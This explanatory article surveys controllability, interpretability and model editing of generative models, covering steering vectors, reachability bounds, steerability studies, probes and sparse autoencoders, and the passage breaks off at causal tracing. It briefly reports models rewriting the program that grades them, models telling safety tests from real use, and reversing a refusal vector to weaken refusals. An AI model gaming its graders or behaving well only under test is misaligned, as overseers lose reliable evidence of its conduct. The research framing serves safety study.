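# Controllability, interpretability and model editing in generative models for AI safety

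## What are controllability, interpretability and model editing, and why do they matter for AI safety?

Controllability, interpretability and model editing are three connected areas of research on generative models, the AI systems that write text and make images. Controllability research measures whether an input or intervention can make a model behave as requested. Interpretability research looks for what inside the model produces a behaviour. Model editing changes a trained model and aims to alter one fact, concept or behaviour while leaving the rest alone. All three areas exist because nobody writes the rules that a generative model follows. Developers choose an architecture and training data, and an optimisation procedure sets the model's parameters, so developers can't fix unwanted behaviour by correcting a line of code.

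### Generative models

A generative model is a probability distribution learned from data. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) defines it as a family of distributions over data points x, such as sentences or pictures, with one distribution for each setting of the model's weights. Training adjusts these weights, which are numbers, to bring the model's distribution close to the one the data came from. Most uses add an input c, such as a prompt, and sample from the conditional distribution p(x | c).

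Every output is a sample, so the same prompt can give different replies, and a statement about a model's behaviour is a statement about probabilities. "The model refuses dangerous requests" means that, for prompts of that kind, most of the probability is on refusals. Changing the behaviour means moving probability from some outputs to others. The three ways to do this are to change c, change the weights, or intervene in the computation that leads from c to x.

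### How a language model produces the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose a customer writes to a shop's chatbot, "can i send these shoes back". The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Each vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer then adds its result to the stream.

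Each layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions. For every position it computes a query vector, and for that position and all earlier ones a key vector and a value vector. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the corresponding value gets, and the weighted sum of the values goes into the residual stream. This is how information about "shoes" can reach the end of the sentence, where the reply will begin. The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range, a layer that receives h₀ computes

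z = h₀ + attention(h₀)

h₁ = z + MLP(z)

and hands h₁ to the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. "Sure" may get 40 per cent, "Yes" 30, "Certainly" 2. The software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again for the next.

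Much of what follows depends on the distinction between weights and activations. Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. A modern model has between a billion and a trillion of them, and after training they are the same for every user and every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes between prompt and output, including the residual stream, and they are different for every text. Each layer only adds to the residual stream (hence the plus signs in the two formulas), so a vector that someone adds at layer 10 carries on to later layers, along with everything the model itself put there.

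### How a diffusion model produces an image

A diffusion model works on the whole image at once. It starts from random noise and runs the same network on it repeatedly. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampling procedure removes part of that noise, often adding a little fresh noise back. Developers train the network by adding known amounts of noise to real images and adjusting the weights so that its estimates match the noise they added.

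A text encoder, usually a separate network, turns the prompt into vectors. Attention layers inside the denoising network use those vectors at every step so that the emerging image fits the prompt. Many systems denoise a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. Some recent generators use a closely related method, flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to image and the sampler takes small steps along it. These networks also have weights and activations, so the ways of intervening are broadly the same as for text models, except that an intervention acts on an image that changes from step to step.

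### Four places to change behaviour

The shop's chatbot answers "Sure, no problem!" and the owner wants it to reply more formally. There are four places to make the change.

The easiest way to control a model is through the prompt. For example, the owner can put "Reply in formal English" before the customer's message. This doesn't change the weights. Attention carries information from the instruction to the positions where the model generates its reply, making "Certainly" more likely and "Sure" less likely. In *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2025) give a similar politeness instruction as the simplest form of control. They call hand-written prompts effective but brittle, because a model can ignore or override them. This can happen because the model receives the instruction as text, through the same channel as the customer's message.

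The owner's engineer could instead change the activations while the model runs, which is activation steering. She collects pairs of sentences that differ only in how formal they are, runs them through the model, records the activations at some layer, and averages the difference between the formal and the informal member of each pair. The result is a steering vector v. During each reply, a few lines of code replace the activation h with

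h′ = h + αv

where the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes towards slang, and α = 0 gives back the original model. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, build their vectors by this recipe, and one of them contrasts formal with colloquial language.

Further training changes the model's weights. In fine-tuning, the engineer collects customer questions with formal replies and trains the model on them. Each training step calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the formal reply, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability. She could also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule rates their formality, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. After either kind of training, the model is formal by default, with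 no instruction in the prompt. But the engineer doesn't choose which weights change or by how much, and the model's other habits may change along with its tone. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists such drift as a drawback of full fine-tuning, along with its need for large amounts of data and computing power.

Finally, the engineer can calculate a change to the trained model's weights and apply it directly. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses a formula to convert a steering direction into changes to particular attention and MLP components, with no training run. The edited model replies formally in every conversation unless she undoes the change or loads an unedited copy. Tone is a less common target for such edits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the scope of knowledge editing as primarily factual, and a more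 typical edit would correct the name of the shop's director.

The four methods overlap. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats a layer as computing Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a constant vector (the bias). Fine-tuning a layer changes both W and b, while activation steering changes only b, so a fixed steering vector amounts to a weight edit that can be switched off. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) likewise places prompts, activation vectors and weights on one continuum, from least to most permanent. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) also list the decoding rule, which picks a token from the probabilities. In practice, the differences that matter are how easily a change can be undone and who can make it. Any customer can write a prompt, but making arbitrary changes to activations or weights requires access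 to the model itself, which only the developer has unless the weights are published.

### What the three areas offer each other

Controllability is the degree to which some allowed input or intervention can bring a model to each requested output, from any starting context. It depends on which interventions are allowed, since a steering vector may produce an output that a ten-word prompt cannot. It also depends on the starting context, so getting a model to reply formally to a polite customer does not show that it can be made to reply formally to an angry one. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with autopilots and power grids, gives exact versions of this definition.

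Interpretability is the study of which activations or weights are responsible for a model's behaviour. Its tools include sparse autoencoders, which express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and causal tracing, which restores parts of a disrupted computation to find which ones recover the correct answer. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability because it seeks to explain the mechanism behind a behaviour, not just correlations between inputs and outputs.

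Alpay and Alpay describe model editing as taking a prompt that the model answers wrongly or with outdated information and making the wanted answer probable, while changing the model as little as possible and keeping its behaviour on all other inputs the same. The last condition is the difficult one because it covers everything else anyone might type.

Interpretability could help with controllability and model editing by showing where in the model to intervene. If an engineer knew the layer and direction in which the model represents formality, she would not have to try every layer or retrain the whole network. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) cites a survey that arranges the field in this order, as "Locate, Steer, and Improve".

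Interventions also test interpretations. For example, a direction in the activations that is strong whenever the text is formal might represent formality, or it might represent the long words common in formal text. Adding the direction while the model writes a reply helps to tell the two apart. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states the principle that if a feature is causal, changing it should change the behaviour predictably. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an intervention can disturb several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, and so counts successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation. Measurements of controllability then show whether the intervention is useful, by testing whether it reaches outputs that prompts do not and whether asking for slightly more formality produces slightly more.

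Researchers disagree about how much understanding control requires. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue from the history of engineering that it may not take much. Engineers made jet engines safe without a complete analysis of them, by sensing a few important quantities and correcting them through feedback. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* requires that, where safety is at stake, an intervention be robust, specific and mechanistically understood, because otherwise it may suppress the symptoms and leave the computation behind them in place. Which view is right probably depends on the behaviour. Formality can be judged from the reply alone, but a reply can sound honest without being honest, so the jet engine is a poor guide to controlling honesty unless the sensor measures honesty itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unsettled both how to make steering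 more precise and whether dividing a network "at its true joints" would help with editing.

### Origins in image generators

Both kinds of intervention have precursors in generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that predate today's diffusion models. A GAN turns a random vector z, the latent code, into a picture in a single pass. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) compared the averaged codes of faces looking left and right, and used the resulting "turn" vector to rotate other faces. It also switched off internal feature maps associated with windows to make the network draw bedrooms without windows. A later survey, *GAN Inversion* (2021), writes the general method for editing a latent code as z′ = z + αn, which is the steering formula with a latent code in place of an activation. *GANSpace* (2020) looked for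 useful directions without choosing a concept beforehand, by finding those along which the codes or internal features vary most.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited a model's weights. They treated one layer as a memory that pairs keys with values, and overwrote a chosen pair so that, for example, trees would grow out of church towers in every new picture. Methods for rewriting facts in language models later used the same idea. Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* that the older techniques do not carry over easily to generators that work in many steps.

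### The safety reasons

These tools matter for safety partly because they can remove hazardous behaviour without retraining, which is slow and expensive for a large model. Amo Alonso and Pavone add that safety requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings in ways that no training run can list in advance. An intervention at run time can adapt to each case. *Steering Fields* (2026) applies this to image generators, recomputing the steering direction at each step of generation to keep unsafe content out of the picture. A weight edit suits cases where the behaviour should disappear for every user. Anyone who has the weights can undo either method by removing the steering code or training the behaviour back in, and reversing the sign of a vector that strengthens refusals will tend to weaken them.

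The tools might also correct a model whose training went wrong. Reinforcement learning optimises a score that only approximates what the developers want. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a coding task in which the model under training could rewrite the program that graded it. More training against the same score would reinforce the fault. If researchers could find what the model had learned, they could try to remove it directly, without relying on that score.

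Developers also need to check what a model would do when its words are not good evidence. They judge models largely by testing them and reading the output. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international report of that name, notes that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use, which undermines the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass. Activations provide a second source of evidence besides the model's text. Developers can also use steering to weaken whatever inside the model signals "this is a test" and see whether its behaviour changes. The tools need to be most reliable for this use, because their failures can go unnoticed. The shop would notice the odd letters that a poor formality vector produces, but a poor deception detector may simply report no deception.

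## Can a generative model be brought to any output a user requests?

Suppose the shop's owner, who wanted formal replies, now wants a reply that scores exactly 0.25 on a formality scale from 0 to 1, whatever the customer wrote before it. There may be no prompt that produces such a reply, or a prompt that works in one conversation may fail in another. The model may also be able to write at every level of formality and still answer a request for 0.25 with a reply that scores 0.6. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) defines each of these failures mathematically and detects them by sampling.

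### A conversation as a control system

Control theory describes a system by its state, the inputs that someone can apply to it and the outputs that someone can measure. In GenCtrl the system is a conversation. The starting context x₀ is the text already there when control begins, such as the customer's first message. At each turn the user applies an input u, and the model's next reply becomes the new state:

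xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

Here φ stands for the whole model, whose internals the method never examines. The readout h is a fixed function that maps a reply to a measured value y. For formality, h is a separate neural network that scores text, and for length it can be a line of code that counts characters. The input could be a steering vector, but all the experiments use prompts.

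The reachable set contains every value that some allowed sequence of inputs produces from one given starting context:

R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y }

The controllable set contains the values that can be reached from every starting context using inputs from the allowed set U. A single starting context could make this set empty, so Cheng and colleagues use the α-controllable set, which contains the values that can be reached from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting contexts. They measure calibration separately, by the correlation between requested and measured values and by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two.

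The reachable set depends heavily on U, the set of allowed inputs. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), an early control theory of prompting, used an algorithm to search for up to ten tokens that, when put in front of a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. The added tokens did not have to make sense. On three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, the search succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the chosen token was the passage's real next token, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was any of the 75 tokens the model originally rated most likely. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer tokens were added. A single token is a much easier target than a property of a whole reply, but the result makes it risky to call an output unreachable after trying only sensible requests.

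### How many conversations does a guarantee need?

Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues estimate both sets from samples. They divide the output scale into N bins. For example, if formality is scored from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins. They ignore any bin that randomly drawn inputs hit with probability below a threshold p. They then calculate how many conversations, m, to run from one starting context to hit each remaining bin at least once.

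If a bin has probability p or more, one sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and all m samples miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance that at least one stays empty is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no more than δ_R, the accepted chance of error, and solving for m gives the first theorem:

m ≥ max( N, log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p) )

For ten bins, with p and δ_R both 0.05, the second term is log(0.005) / log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. The bound needs no assumptions about the model. Cheng and colleagues tested the bound by running their procedure 200 times, using 10,000 replies from Gemma3-4B, a small Google language model, as a stand-in for the true distribution. With 104 samples, the procedure reached the guaranteed confidence, though about 40 would have been enough.

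The second theorem gives the number of starting contexts, k. The procedure draws k contexts, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the values that appear in all of them. A value that fewer than 1 − α of contexts can reach ought to drop out, and the chance that it survives k draws is below (1 − α)ᵏ. Let ε be the tolerated amount of wrongly kept values and δ_C the chance of exceeding it. Then

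k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, this is log(0.0025) / log(0.9) = 56.9, or 57 contexts.

It is tempting to multiply the two numbers, run 57 × 104 = 5,928 conversations and claim 95 per cent confidence. The claim would be badly wrong. Each reachable set is correct with probability 0.95, but the argument needs all 57 to be correct at once, and 0.95⁵⁷ is about 0.05. The joint guarantee is

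(1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ

which here comes to roughly 5 per cent confidence instead of 95. The error allowed per context has to be far smaller. If δ_C is 0.025, for example, k rises to 64 and δ_R has to be about 0.0004. Fortunately m depends only on the logarithm of δ_R, so cutting the error more than a hundredfold takes m from 104 to just 198. The total is then 12,672 conversations. The GenCtrl software searches for the split between δ_C and δ_R that keeps this total lowest.

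A value missing from the estimate is called "unreachable", but the guarantee is only that inputs drawn from the chosen distribution rarely produce it. With p = 0.05, the procedure may miss an output that one prompt in 25 elicits, which is far too coarse for most safety questions. Cheng and colleagues calculate how many samples are needed to test whether prompts can bring a model's toxicity to any level between 0 and 0.4, with eight bins and p = 0.001. They get 2,204, but their calculation mixes two bases of logarithm, and their formula gives 5,073. For outputs that one prompt in a million elicits, the formula gives about five million samples.

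The procedure is also stricter than the definition it is meant to estimate. In a toy example from the paper, a user can get sentences of length 2, 3, 5 or 8, each from exactly three of four possible openings. At α = 0.25, all four lengths count as controllable. But the procedure intersects the sets of lengths reachable from each opening, and the result is empty because no length is reachable from all four. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues' claim that their estimate has no false negatives. A finding that a model is controllable is therefore better supported than a finding that it isn't.

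### Simple requests that models fail

In the main experiment, three small language models (SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B) had to write a story with a given percentage of formality. Another model wrote the opening lines used as starting contexts. After each attempt, the model received an automatic message with its score and a request to try again, for up to five turns.

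Without examples, Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and SmolLM3-3B all leaned towards formal text, and none was fully controllable. When the first prompt included five sentences labelled with their formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

The transcripts suggest that Qwen3-4B managed this by taking the nearest example and changing the words around it. One of its five examples was "Wow I'm so tired", labelled 25 per cent formal. Asked for 25.65 per cent, it wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27. After the correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24. This worked less well at the top of the scale. Asked for 96.31 per cent, it produced a series of stiff sentences that all scored above 99.6, and after four corrections it repeated one of them. These still count as hits because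 the tolerance is ten points. More generally, feedback often sent the score past the target, even though every message contained both the requested and the actual score.

Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without examples. The share of the range the models could control kept growing with size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. At 14 billion, the mean error was still about 0.25. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average, so the largest model was only modestly better than one that ignored the number in the request. Improving the prompt helped more on this task than using a much larger model. With five examples and feedback, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09.

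Results on one task said little about the next:

| Requested property (five examples given) | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | partly controllable | fully | fully |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | below Gemma | below Gemma | 80% of range |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% of range | 7% | 61% |
| Odd or even number | not fully | fully | not fully |

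When Qwen3-4B could not meet a word-length request, it tended to output stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

Image generators had trouble with simple requests. Cheng and colleagues asked for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, usually drew more objects when asked for more, with a median correlation above 0.9, but its median error was 3.52 objects. A detection program counted the objects, so some of that error may come from miscounting. The test started from an empty context, so it measured reachability and not controllability across contexts. The models did even worse on position, favouring the centre whether asked to put an object there or in a corner.

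Colour saturation is the clearest case of models that can produce the full range of values but are not calibrated to requests. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images at every level of saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual levels was below 0.1. The paper's main text lists saturation as not controllable, while its appendix calls these two models theoretically controllable. The appendix is right by the paper's definitions, but a user who wanted 30 per cent saturation would have to keep generating images until one happened to have it.

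All of these findings are specific to the settings studied. Cheng and colleagues state that a guarantee does not carry over to a new distribution of prompts, a new readout or new starting contexts. The method also scales poorly to many properties at once, because the number of bins grows. They suggest working around this by using very few bins, for instance one for safe outputs and one for unsafe.

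Their models were also small. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested larger ones, up to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, on rewriting text. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so each text is a point in a four-dimensional space. If z₀ is the original, z\* the target and ẑ the model's rewrite, the steering error is the distance between z\* and ẑ. The part of this error along the requested change, z\* − z₀, is miscalibration, meaning the model did too much or too little of what the user asked for. The part at right angles to it consists of changes the user didn't ask for.

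Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.452, against 0.770 for random choices. Miscalibration fell with model size, from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion one, but side effects changed little. Even in the best model, the unrequested part of the change was typically 0.718 times the size of the whole change, so a request for more formal text might also return text that was longer or harder to read. The prompts may have caused some of the miscalibration, because they used words like "slightly" and "much" instead of numbers. The error fell considerably when Chang and colleagues drew many rewrites and kept the best, so the models could produce better answers than they normally gave.

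### What a model can produce and what users can get

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, built a user study around that difference. Let r measure how well an output serves a user's purpose. Let r\*(X) be the best score of any possible output, r\*(S) the best score among outputs the model can produce, and r(h) the score of the output that the user actually ends up with. Then

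r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which training a more capable model can shrink. The second is the steerability gap, which remains even if the model can produce exactly what the user wants. Most tests of image generators measure only the quality and variety of their output, so they address only the producibility gap.

To isolate the second gap, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate a goal image, which ensured that the model could produce it, and then asked a person to reproduce the image with the same model. Participants had five attempts and saw the result of each prompt before writing the next. The study covered ten image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 554 goal images and 277 participants. Other people then gave 18,550 ratings of the results.

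The raters found 60 per cent of the attempts unsatisfactory and said they would be very satisfied with only 10 per cent. Practice helped little. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some of the failures came from the models, not just from the users' descriptions. In 54 per cent of cases, raters judged that a participant's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model had made from it. That figure is indistinguishable from half, given a standard error of seven points, but even half means that the models often failed to follow adequate descriptions.

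Vafa and colleagues then tested how much of the improvement came from learning. They gave a language model each participant's first prompt, but not the goal image or the resulting image, and had it write variations. With as many attempts as the humans, the model achieved 52 per cent of the human improvement from first to best image, and with 20 attempts it achieved 87 per cent. Much of the apparent skill at prompting therefore comes from having more images to choose from.

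Letting participants choose the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, made no significant difference, so their failures don't seem to come from not knowing which seed had produced the goal. Restricting one generator to a few seeds made it easier to steer but reduced the range of images it could make. The two gaps need separate measurements because a model that always produced the same image would be perfectly steerable in this sense but useless.

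A smaller study of five language models had a similar result. Participants tried to get a model to rewrite a news headline into a goal version that the same model had written earlier. To keep them from simply dictating the answer, they were not allowed to use words that appeared in the goal headline but not in the original. Raters were very satisfied with 17 per cent of the results, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time.

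Changing the interface helped more than rewriting prompts. In a further study with 500 participants, Vafa and colleagues let people type one prompt and then choose repeatedly between the current image and two variations of it. They used reinforcement learning with simulated users to set how different the variations should be at each stage. On ordinary pictures, the final image was better than the first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for typed prompts, and the average gain in similarity was about twice as large. The generators in these studies could produce the target images, but ordinary users mostly could not get them. These generators date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow descriptions better. The task is also stricter than most real use, since few people need one exact picture.

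### More specific requests

Requests in the formality experiments specified an exact amount of formality. A request can also be specific about wording, and the results then depend on the kind of input. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests this with three levels of request. At the first level, the model should express something general, such as autonomy. At the second, it should do so in a particular way, by presenting decisions as its own free choice. At the third, it should use a particular expression, here "self-authored". Each level has eight targets for each of three subjects: personality, sentiment and features of language.

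Xu and colleagues compared prompts with three ways of computing a steering vector on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how well it expressed the target, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The harmonic mean of the three scores punishes a method that does badly on any one of them. For Gemma-2-9B, the averages were:

| Method | Level 1: what to express | Level 3: exact expression |
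|---|---|---|
| Prompt | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |
| Steering vector, principal components (PCA) | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| Steering vector, difference of averages (DiffMean) | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| Steering vector, trained on preferences (RePS) | 2.94 | 1.72 |

Xu and colleagues report that control often degrades at finer levels. This happened with the steering vectors, while prompts held steady. At the first level, the DiffMean and RePS vectors came close to prompts, but the PCA vector was well behind. At the third level, two of the three vectors scored about 0.07, no better than the unmodified model. A plausible reason is that a prompt can contain the required expression, whereas a vector has to make one particular string likely by shifting the whole computation.

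So prompts are good at specifying which words to use but, judging by GenCtrl, poor at specifying how much of a quality a text should have. SteerEval does not test the latter. It also covers only single replies with one target at a time, and no safety-critical behaviour.

### Models as nested feedback systems

Amo Alonso and Pavone propose to use the kind of feedback that made jet engines safe throughout a generative model, in a framework they call Controllable AI. Amo Alonso is also an author of GenCtrl, which supplies the framework's account of reachability. The proposal treats a generative model as four dynamical systems, one inside another, each running along its own axis:

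| Axis | One step | What changes | Where control can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | one position in the sequence | information carried between positions | design of the attention mechanism or its replacement |
| Depth | one layer | activations | a correction between layers |
| Generation | one new token or denoising step | the unfinished output | the rule that extends or refines it |
| Interaction | one exchange with a user or environment | the context | the next prompt or other intervention |

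Each step along an outer axis requires going through every step of the axes inside it. An exchange with a user takes many generation steps, each generation step passes through all the layers, and each layer processes the whole sequence.

The depth axis has the simplest worked example. A linear sensor reads a property such as negative sentiment from the activation h:

ζ = Wᵀh + b

The engineer sets an acceptable band for ζ. While the reading stays inside the band, the controller does nothing. If the reading goes above the upper limit ζ_max, the controller adds

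u = (ζ_max − ζ) W / ‖W‖²

Substituting h + u into the sensor formula gives exactly ζ_max, and u is the smallest change that achieves this. A fixed steering vector adds the same change whether or not a correction is needed. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that this controller made text from Llama-3-8B less negative while keeping it natural, and slowed a simulated robot without lowering its success rate. On the generation axis, they cite Manta-LM, a model that adjusts its generation at every step towards a target for the finished output. Its final error was about a tenth of that of token-by-token generation or discrete diffusion.

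These controllers work, but their guarantees are limited. The depth formula guarantees only the sensor's reading at one layer. Whether the finished text is less negative depends on how well the sensor tracks negativity and how later layers process the corrected activation, which only experiments can settle. On the interaction axis, GenCtrl's conversations show that feedback alone is not enough, since models still overshot after receiving their exact score on every attempt. An engineer would normally fix overshoot by adjusting the size of the correction, but that is hard when the correction is a sentence whose effect on the model nobody can predict.

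The larger goal is one coordinated system of control, which does not exist yet. Amo Alonso and Pavone acknowledge that every controller they describe was designed and tested on one axis at a time. In deployment the controllers would interfere with each other. For example, a new prompt can change a generation controller's target. Control engineers have methods for nested loops in power plants and aircraft, but no one has applied them to a full generative model.

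Amo Alonso and Pavone also suggest that regulators could use reachability results as certificates, arguing that such a certificate "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution". That claim is wrong for reachability, and the limitations section of GenCtrl directly contradicts it. Amo Alonso and Pavone's own illustration uses Gemma3-4B's formality results from prompts without examples, and they describe the uncovered part of the range as a region that no admissible sequence of interventions can reach. But that test used only one request template and one feedback template, with the numbers filled in. Adding five example sentences made the entire range reachable. A certificate that a dangerous output is unreachable would have the same weakness if the test used ordinary requests and an attacker used the kind of automated search that Bhargava and colleagues ran.

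## How do researchers find what inside a model produces a behaviour?

GenCtrl treats the model as a black box. An engineer who wants to steer activations or edit weights has to look inside the model, because she must choose a layer, a token position and usually a direction. She can collect evidence by reading or by writing. Reading means finding an activation that predicts a behaviour, such as a number that is high whenever the reply is formal. Writing means changing an activation and seeing the behaviour change.

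Reading a property from a model's activations and steering the model's behaviour can each succeed without the other. A model may compute how formal a customer's message is but never use the result in its reply, so an engineer can read the formality, but changing it won't affect the reply. Adding a vector to the activations may make replies formal even if the model never produces anything like that vector by itself.

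### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. Its input is a set of labelled texts, say a thousand formal messages and a thousand informal ones. The engineer runs each text through the model, records the activation h at one layer and position, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that

p(formal | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

agrees with the labels as often as possible. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model's own weights stay as they were. The output is the direction w, along with the probe's accuracy on texts that she kept out of the fitting. Repeating this at every layer shows where formality becomes readable. Amo Alonso and Pavone's sensor for negative sentiment has the same linear form.

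High accuracy means that h contains information about formality, or about something that goes along with it, such as long words. Later layers may not use this information, because the residual stream carries forward a lot of information from the input whether or not it affects the output.

Interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses did this for networks with random weights. It compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Similarly, an engineer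 who probes 32 layers at ten positions makes 320 comparisons, and about 16 of them will look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. A natural test for a probe is to refit it on an untrained copy of the network and see how accurate it still is.

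A probe's accuracy in reading a concept is also weak evidence about what steering along its direction will do. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accepts that concepts are often easy to read out, but trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. In the later layers, this direction evidently did not act as a scale for one concept, as researchers using a probe may assume it would.

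### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, someone has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a large collection of activations from one place in the model, without labels. It is a small network that computes

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f is much longer than h, with perhaps 65,000 entries for an activation of 4,000 numbers. Each entry fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column dᵢ of W_d is that feature's direction in the dictionary. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a sum of directions, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, plus a constant. Training minimises, averaged over all the activations,

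L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The sum penalises active features, so most entries of f end up at zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the SAE could copy h number by number, and its features would explain nothing. Developers also fix the length of the dictionary directions, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making f smaller and the directions longer.

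The penalty shrinks the strengths of the features that stay active. Suppose that h is exactly a times one direction of length 1. The SAE then picks f = a − λ/2, which minimises (a − f)² + λf. Every feature comes out too weak by λ/2, and the SAE sets features weaker than λ/2 to zero. One remedy is the K-sparse SAE, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained K-sparse SAEs on image generators and found, for example, one feature for a cat's whole face and others for its eyes and mouth.

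The output is a dictionary of numbered, unnamed directions, called features. To label a feature automatically, software collects the passages that activate it most strongly and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. A second model can check the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

Such labels describe what activates a unit, and they can miss what the unit then does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example involving neurons, the single units inside an MLP, which researchers label in much the same way. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its automatic description doesn't mention John. The labelling tool may also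 examine the wrong part of the text. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata (October 2026), describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated jobs. It was often detecting that "boat" was the next word, which the tool had missed because it considered only the preceding text.

SAE reconstructions also leave out information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model's next-token predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, which can add further errors. Bushnaq thinks many people missed how serious the damage was because papers reported it on a linear scale, where a rise in prediction loss from 1.5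 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, although it is far more serious. Newer SAEs may do better. Still, if an auditor searches an SAE's dictionary for a deception feature and finds none, the feature may be in the part the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Even a good label for a feature is only an interpretation. An engineer can test the label by adding a multiple of the feature's direction dᵢ to the activations, which is also how steering uses features. Natural language autoencoders, a more recent tool, produce a description in words instead of a list of features.

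### Causal tracing and activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another, so it tests writing directly. Causal tracing, a form of it introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looks for the activations that carry a fact. The input is a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The procedure takes three runs:

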